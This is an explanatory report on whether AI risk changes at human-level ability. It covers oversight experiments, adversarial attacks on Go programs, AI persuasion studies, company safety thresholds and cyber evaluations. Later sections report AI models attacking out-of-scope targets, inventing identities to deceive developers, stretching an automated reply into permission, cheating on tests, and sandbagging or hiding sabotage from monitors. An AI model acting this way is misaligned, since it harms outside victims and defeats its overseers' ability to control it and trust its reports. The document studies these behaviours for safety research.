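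This comparison is rough because chess programs now earn their ratings mostly against other programs, and the yearly record in Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) combines two sources. Averages over decades can also hide jumps, but these show no sign that progress sped up or stalled at human level.

Progress in Go was much faster. In 2014, the best programs needed a head start of four stones to beat a professional. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion on equal terms, and five months later beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. So programs can go from below professional level to beating the best players in a couple of years, which leaves their opponents little time to adjust.

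People remained useful in chess for a while after programs surpassed them. In a 2005 tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, two amateurs with ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Former world champion Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer alone. *AI in Chess* dates the end of this period to about 2014, though Gwern reports that human mistakes were deciding games by 2007, which suggests the decline began earlier.

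If people stopped adding anything to chess programs' play in about 2014, the programs were by then perhaps 200 to 350 Elo points ahead of the best human players. By the Elo formula, a person that far behind would score only 12% to 24% against the program alone. So in chess, people could still catch some of a machine's mistakes well after they could no longer beat it.

Elite chess players also learned from the machines. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an analysis of 2.8 million of their decisions, finds large improvements after personal computers and the internet arrived in the late 1990s, and again after neural-network chess programs appeared in the late 2010s. The players still did not catch up, because the programs improved too.

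### When a human reviewer makes things worse

Many plans for safe AI have a person review the system's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes. Each is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If the typical spread on a test is about 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

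| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people usually did better with AI than alone, but where the AI outperformed people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people advised by the AI with 69%. In the same study, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the machine.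 People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

Reviewers find it harder to improve an AI's answers as the AI gets more accurate. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer who reverses ten answers at random will, on average, spoil nine correct ones and fix one mistake, leaving 82 right. To avoid lowering the score, at least half of the answers the reviewer reverses must be wrong, although only a tenth of all the AI's answers are. If the AI gets 99 right, the reviewer has to find the single mistake without reversing more than one correct answer. A reviewer can help without being better than the AI overall, but must be good at recognising its errors.

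These results are the best experimental support for a threshold at human level, because adding a person goes from helping to hurting once the AI outperforms people. But the threshold depends on how well the particular reviewers do the particular task. Many of them were online workers or students, so an AI could outperform them and still be worse than an expert. Sorting experiments by whether the people or the AI did better also can't show whether the benefit of adding a person disappears abruptly at parity or shrinks gradually as the AI pulls ahead.

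*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later review that AI agents carry out and update themselves, also found an overall loss. It covers generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, whereas most of the earlier experiments used older systems. By 26 October 2026 it had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the first set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

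The new review also finds that people gained more from AI when the AI was better than they were. That gain is measured against people working alone, so it doesn't directly test the 2024 finding that a better AI does worse when combined with people. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this comparison was exploratory. The AI agents could have misread studies, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

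Both reviews measure average performance on tasks where the AI wasn't trying to hide anything. A reviewer who makes a system slightly less accurate may still be worth having if they stop one disastrous action in a thousand. But a system that tried to get past its reviewer would be harder to check than any in these experiments.

### Weak overseers and strong systems

Researchers can study that harder problem without a superhuman system by having a weak AI supervise a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers had a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, label the training examples for GPT-4. They wanted to know whether the student would merely copy its teacher's mistakes, and measured how much of the difference between them it made up:

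gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If a weak teacher model scores 60, its stronger student scores 72, and the same student would score 80 if trained on correct answers, the student has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 60% of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 as the student often reached about the level of GPT-3.5 when the researchers trained it to favor its own confident answers over the teacher's. It did much worse on the kind of data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT to give answers people prefer. A strong student can therefore learn to outperform a weak teacher, but the experiments did not test a student that resists training.

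In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models compete in four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to defeat oversight. They paired models of different strengths and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, as measured on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

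They also considered oversight in a chain, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives their estimates for the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
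|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

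A longer chain of overseers helps only if the task favours the overseer when both sides are equally able. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, the system being checked is 800 points stronger, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. An overseer checking that system directly has a net disadvantage of 400 points and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps, each overseer faces a system only 200 points stronger and has a net advantage of 200 points. Each check then succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time. If the task favours the system being checked, extra steps only add chances to fail. Repeated use also adds chances to fail, so a scheme that works 95% of the time is more likely than not to have failed at least once after 14 uses.

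The ratings in Engels and colleagues' model bend at two points, neither of which is human level. They assume that a system's skill at a game stays flat until it is capable enough to play, rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again once it plays as well as possible. A simple counting game fitted this pattern. Between the two bends, a wider ability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees steadily reduces the overseer's odds of winning, at a rate that depends on the game. In Debate, greater ability improved the judge's results but did little for the debater's. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the side hiding something much more than the side looking for it.

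The experiment couldn't have revealed a special weakness in human overseers because no people played. The researchers told the models to act as opponents. They got the 400-point figures by extrapolating trends from short games to chains that nobody ran, so the percentages are weak predictions for real systems. The evidence better supports the finding that oversight depends on both the capability gap and the task, which makes a single threshold for all oversight unlikely.

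### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

An Elo rating puts all of a player's strength into a single number, so it can miss weaknesses that a particular opponent can exploit. Based on ratings alone, a player 1,500 points below a Go program would be expected to win about one game in 5,600. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The adversary played ordinary Go badly but won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. One of the researchers then learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

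The adversary mostly won by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, a tactic amateurs can easily learn to defend against. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues expected Go to be a good setting for repairing such a weakness, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and defenders knew exactly what to fix. They tested three repairs.

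KataGo's developer had already tried the most direct defense, adding examples of the ring positions to the program's training. After that, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. But a retrained adversary, using a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than the 64 or so it needs to play at a superhuman level. Another adversary exploited a different weakness and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined fewer positions per move.

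Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary to exploit KataGo and then trained KataGo against it. By the end, KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had been trained against. A new adversary still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Finally, the researchers built a Go program with a different kind of neural network to test whether the original design caused the weakness, and the same attack worked on it.

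Superhuman average play therefore doesn't guarantee even competent play in the worst case. This gives people some hope against a hostile system, which may have a weakness that a much weaker opponent can exploit. It also means that superhuman systems may be unreliable guards, because an attacker needs only one situation that they misjudge. But such weaknesses may be hard to find. The attackers in these experiments could query a fixed copy of the program as often as they liked, and the human player learned a method that a machine had discovered. People might not be able to test a fixed copy of a system operating in the world this way.

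### Persuasion

Persuasion lacks the rules and clear winner of a game, but it is much closer to fraud and propaganda. As recently as 2021, an automated debating system couldn't match professional debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations, that tested whether newer models could.

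In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

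| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

As coaching, 43 debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Eight hours may not be a fair test, since chess players had learned from their machines over many years. Still, no human persuader's individual estimate was above the AI's average.

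The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted success very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

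This makes the result look more like an amplified threat than a new one. The AI could present many more arguments before the conversation ended, and may not have found any that people could never think of. But someone using AI to persuade people outside an experiment has no reason to slow it down. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. This was true of human persuaders as well, so the AI exploited a weakness that people already had.

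In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving a few pence to a good cause hardly goes against anyone's self-interest, though, so the result provides little evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

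Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered questions about the policies, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation thus had little lasting effect, but the experiment doesn't show what repeated conversations would do.

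The experiments also relied on text chats between strangers. Participants had agreed to a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a campaign or a fraudster first has to get someone's attention. A friend, doctor or salesperson speaking in person might also be more persuasive than a debater typing to a stranger. The AI has shown superhuman persuasion in text chats, but the experiments do not establish how much of that advantage would remain in other settings.

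### Mathematics that people cannot check in time

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results, including claimed solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

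The release tested whether people had time to check the manuscripts as well as whether they were able to. If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 28 years of continuous work. Experts can share the job, but the few who understand a given problem have other things to do. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who came across a solution to one of his favourite problems and could not make sense of the paper. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it out.

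Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others. OpenAI told Retraction Watch that it had found the problems in its own audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. That is a good sign for the audit, but it doesn't show how many errors remain.

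Mathematics has a remedy that most fields lack: proofs can be written in a language called Lean, precisely enough for a small program to check every step. The checker doesn't need to understand the proof, and it can be far less capable than the system that found it. This is the strongest case for a weak overseer controlling the output of a much stronger system. Formal checking can also be fairly quick. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to produce its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

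According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had formalised 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification. The two figures may measure different things, but both suggest that a large part of the collection still depends on human readers to check it.

Discussing an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that a Lean proof may also rely on an added assumption that nobody has justified, or its formal statement may differ from the claim in the paper. Take the unproved conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number.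 That proof would be valid under the faulty definition, but it would not prove the conjecture.

People therefore have to check the definitions and the final statement, even if they can skip the proof. This is usually much less work, but it isn't trivial for research mathematics. Specialists quoted by the French site Developpez.com in *« De la pure folie »* complained that OpenAI's Lean code was slow to assess and sometimes didn't match the manuscripts. Lean also doesn't show whether a result matters, whether someone else deserves the credit, or why the proof works.

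Engineers who prove safety-critical software correct also need an exact statement of what they are proving. They might prove that a payment system never sends the same transfer twice, no matter how capable the AI that wrote it, but "harms no one" is much harder to state that precisely.

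## Tests of dangerous capabilities and the thresholds developers set

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for particular dangerous abilities, because nobody can prove that a model will harm no one. They also set rules in advance for which results would require stronger protection. Some of these rules reflect the idea that threats change in kind once a model is capable enough, so readers can check where the companies place that change and whether their test results support it.

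### Amplified and new threats in company rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to the two-part view. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical level if it poses a real risk of opening up "a qualitatively new threat vector", a route to such harm that has no close precedent. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

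| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and makes working attacks from them without a person, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
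| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

Human-level ability barely appears in these definitions. In the biology row, "novice" and "expert" describe the person the model helps. Only the Critical threshold for self-improvement mentions a superhuman system, and it requires superhuman ability just in AI research.

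A capability can also reach the Critical threshold without posing an unprecedented threat. A model that could run laboratory equipment and make a known pathogen by itself would reach Critical in biology, although people have made such pathogens before. OpenAI's definition of "new" is also looser than the one in the precedent test. It tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that it wasn't possible with the tools of 2021 at that scale, for that cost, or for that kind of attacker. A crime that AI makes a hundred times cheaper could meet this condition if the total damage were severe enough, but still count as an amplified threat under the four tests.

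Anthropic makes a similar division for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with non-novel weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. This split is cleaner than OpenAI's because it depends on the weapon, not on whether a person takes part. A model that made a known pathogen unaided could be Critical for OpenAI but would seem to fall under CB-1 for Anthropic.

Google DeepMind (2025) puts more weight on severity. It uses Critical Capability Levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and aims to match its precautions to the seriousness of each risk. A familiar kind of attack could therefore need the strictest governance if it did enough damage. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

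OpenAI's definitions may change, because the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect what future models can do and where they run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI described new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development, so its practice has changed even if the published thresholds have not.

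### Tests in biology

The High level in biology concerns what a novice can do with a model's help, so the most direct test is to put novices in a laboratory. In a randomised trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that modelled part of the work of making a virus. Some had AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

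These percentages are 4 people out of 77 with AI and 5 out of 76 without it. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 in favour of the AI group. Even if AI had doubled a novice's chance of finishing, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time.

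Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made the novices somewhat less successful or more than doubled their chance of success. The trial is still evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. It did not test later models, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

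Results on written tests look very different. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote 156 questions about failed experiments, based on procedures from their own laboratories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra answered 48% correctly, or 63% after an adjustment for questions it refused. OpenAI had also tested 12 experts, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36%. A model can therefore explain failed experiments better than most experts, but a novice using it would still have to do the laboratory work. Nobody has measured how much Astra's advantage on written questions would help a novice do that work.

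For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold on all four. On one, which involved predicting which modified viral shells would package successfully, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600. On another, which involved predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, Astra's best score was 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60.

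OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for most of these tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also cover less than designing a new pathogen would involve, so passing them would not prove that a model could design one. Still, a model that outscored most experts at troubleshooting was barely better than its predecessor at one of the skills that OpenAI associates with a new biological threat.

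### Simulated attacks on company networks

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attempt the whole task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and has models try to take control of them. One of these simulated attacks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 attempts by May 2026, but Tech Jack Solutions had not checked this second-hand account against AISI's own report.

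A model's success at a long attack can rise very quickly without any sudden change in its skill. Suppose that every step is equally hard, that one failure ends the attempt, and that s is the chance of completing a step. Then

chance of completing the attack = s^32

A model with a 90% chance of success at each step completes 3% of its attempts. With 95% it completes 19%, and with 99% it completes 72%. Completing 6 out of 10 would require about 98.4% at each step. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry, but they show that a modest improvement in reliability can take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding. That change matters a great deal to the victim, and it need not coincide with any human level of skill.

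Results changed even more sharply on AISI's later test, Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building a well-protected network with no deliberately planted way in, and it predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

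A model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all 12 attempts about 7% of the time, so 12 successes out of 12 don't prove that a model will always succeed. The result is still impressive because the models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They ran experiments to learn how the protected services behaved, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

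The network was easier to attack than a well-defended company's. It had automatic protection but no security staff to notice the attack and respond. AISI had switched off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

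### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI made its decision about Astra before the Zero Energy result. On 7 August 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the definition of Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI had given no earlier model that rating.

Part of the evidence came from standard tests, including one that requires a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, but OpenAI suspects that some of the answers were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test,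 and also found and used two zero-days.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra harder, open-ended work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supplied source code, ordinary research tools and a goal. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts discovered that their copy lacked some protections in the released version, and Astra adapted the attack to that version in another 12 hours. It also found previously unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

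These times can understate the work involved, because Astra could use up to 64 subagents, copies or helpers that each worked on part of the task. If all of them had worked on the browser for the full 41 hours, they would have done 2,624 hours of work, more than a full-time employee does in a year. The published account doesn't establish whether Astra's decisive advantage was better ideas or more work in parallel.

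Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest gain listed in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was on easy challenges, where the success rate rose from 14% to 63%. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

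This makes the Critical rating look partly precautionary. OpenAI's definition refers to zero-days in "many" hardened critical systems, but its two most persuasive demonstrations involved one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results also suggest that limits remain, which the label might hide. But the definition also covers a model that carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a general goal, and Astra's later success at Zero Energy is closer to that. Waiting for proof against many critical systems would also have left a dangerous model under weaker controls.

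### What is new about a Critical cyberattack

Human experts already find previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems and build working attacks from them. They also plan long break-ins against well-protected organisations. The harm therefore fails the precedent test, even when the particular flaw is new.

Scale is a better explanation for the Critical label. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that novel cyber operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. Their scarcity has protected many possible victims. Because using a zero-day may reveal it, an attacker who has spent months developing one has reason to save it for a valuable target. That reason is much weaker if the attacker can easily make another.

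GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run at Zero Energy cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 such runs. A criminal might not be able to do the same today, because real targets would differ and the publicly available models have safeguards that AISI removed for its tests. But a small organisation that has been safe because no skilled attacker would bother with it may need a different defence. That could meet the defence test, even though AI is only making an old kind of attack more common.

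What is new is that an attack no longer needs anyone with expert skill. A criminal still chooses the target and is still the threat actor, but police and intelligence agencies can no longer find capable attackers by watching the few people who know how to do the work.

At the Critical level, OpenAI plans for both criminals who use the model and attacks that the model starts without authorisation. However, a model can start such an attack before reaching that level. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not among the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The *Preparedness Framework* also mentions, under High cybersecurity, that a model able to act for a long time might get past the company's isolation and monitoring. The High level, which is supposed to cover existing threats, therefore already includes the model itself as a possible new threat actor.

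### Staying within scope

Whether a capable model attacks an unauthorised target also depends on how it behaves when it cannot complete its task legitimately. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gave models especially hard hacking problems and hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test equipment. This copy was a "honeypot", a tempting target that the models should leave alone. Reaching it took substantial work, so a model was unlikely to do so by accident. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the honeypot in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

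AISI found nearly the reverse in a different simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people use. Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

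The table shows these results beside those from three other tests in the system card. The rates measure different behaviour, so only comparisons within a row are useful.

| Tester and situation | What counted as overstepping | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, very hard hacking problems | Substantial attack on the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI, office work with a barrier | Looking for a way around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
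| OpenAI, after a monitor blocked a command | Retrying the command or bypassing the monitor | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI, replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks | Serious action a user would object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| AISI, simulated hacking problems | Completed supply-chain attack on an outside target | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two hacking tests offered different kinds of shortcut, and a model that avoids one may still take the other. OpenAI's honeypot was part of the test equipment, and attacking it was a way to cheat on the assigned problem. OpenAI says it did not train Astra for this particular test, though it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. In AISI's simulation, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident, so the model could look for a way forward through someone else's software.

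Another difference is that the honeypot result includes failed attacks, while AISI's 29.2% covers only completed ones. A more capable model will complete more attacks even if it is no more willing to try. For example, if both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, Astra would reach 29.2% by succeeding in 73% of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol would reach 6.3% by succeeding in about 16%. But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate overall, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

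Clearer instructions evidently prevent most of the attacks, but anyone relying on them has to foresee what the model might otherwise treat as permitted. In an early round that OpenAI describes in the system card, Astra overstepped in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when AISI's instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. It is unclear why the 12% differs from the later 29.2%, since AISI may have changed the situation or what it counted.

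Astra often asked permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a person. This looks more like an agent interpreting its permission as broadly as possible than one carrying out a settled plan to defeat its overseers, though the damage to an outside victim could be the same.

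Neither test reliably shows what Astra would do outside a test. AISI used other language models to simulate the network and everyone on it, and Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 29.2% figure greatly overstates the danger. But AISI notes that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope, so it would not be much protection if Astra attacked only when it believed it was in a simulation. OpenAI's result of zero has a similar weakness, because Astra may behave well when it suspects a test. No number of runs can establish that the true rate is zero, and even 300 runs without a failure would be consistent with a rate of about 1%.

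GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior depended heavily on the situation. It pursued the honeypot in more than half of OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, but Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that it tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's ordinary cybersecurity tests. Every model AISI examined in those tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. A claim that Astra is "more aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore reasonable for most of the situations OpenAI tried, but not for AISI's supply-chain simulation.

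### Where human level enters the rules

OpenAI does measure models against human ability in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework divides the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier falls short of experts at complex work and deceives only when a tester strongly prompts it to. A model in the middle tier roughly matches an expert and can reliably avoid detection. A model in the highest tier outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is escaping control.

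OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. They tie the ability to work to the ability to avoid detection, but Astra's results suggest that the two can develop separately. Astra solved about 78% of the problems on a test of finding real mistakes in OpenAI's research experiments, which is below the level that OpenAI associates with High self-improvement. Yet when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing, and sometimes hide sabotage from them.

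Those monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes while it works. Astra controls that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which probably limits what it can hide for now. But this defence is already getting weaker, for reasons that have little to do with whether the model is better than people at everything else.

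The idea of a human threshold is easier to defend when applied to one field at a time. The Critical cybersecurity level roughly describes a model that can do what the best human attackers do, without human involvement. Expert attackers are scarce, and many people have relied on that scarcity as a defence without noticing. A model that reaches the Critical level can remove it. In cybersecurity, the threat therefore changes in kind near expert level rather than above it, largely because such models can be run cheaply and in large numbers.

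General human-level intelligence doesn't coincide with these thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, but the model didn't reach any Critical threshold in biology or the High threshold on the research test. Nobody could have predicted all three results just by judging whether Astra was more intelligent than a person. Models that OpenAI placed below Critical had already attacked targets nobody told them to attack, which is the threat that most clearly involves a new kind of actor.

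## Recorded attacks and unauthorized actions by AI systems

Tests can measure what a model is able to do, but not what people will choose to do with it or how it will behave when its developer's controls fail. Recorded attacks give some evidence on both. In most of them, people used AI to attack other people, but in a few, AI agents attacked targets that nobody had given them.

### Familiar attacks at greater speed

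The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mostly expects AI to amplify existing threats. Its report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources. According to Digitpatrox's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the NCSC thinks it highly likely that break-ins will become more numerous and more damaging through the "evolution and enhancement" of existing methods. Intertek, a testing and certification company, reports that the NCSC also expects AI to shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it. The NCSC expects that by 2027, advanced attackers who have the skill to adapt AI will find more zero-days.

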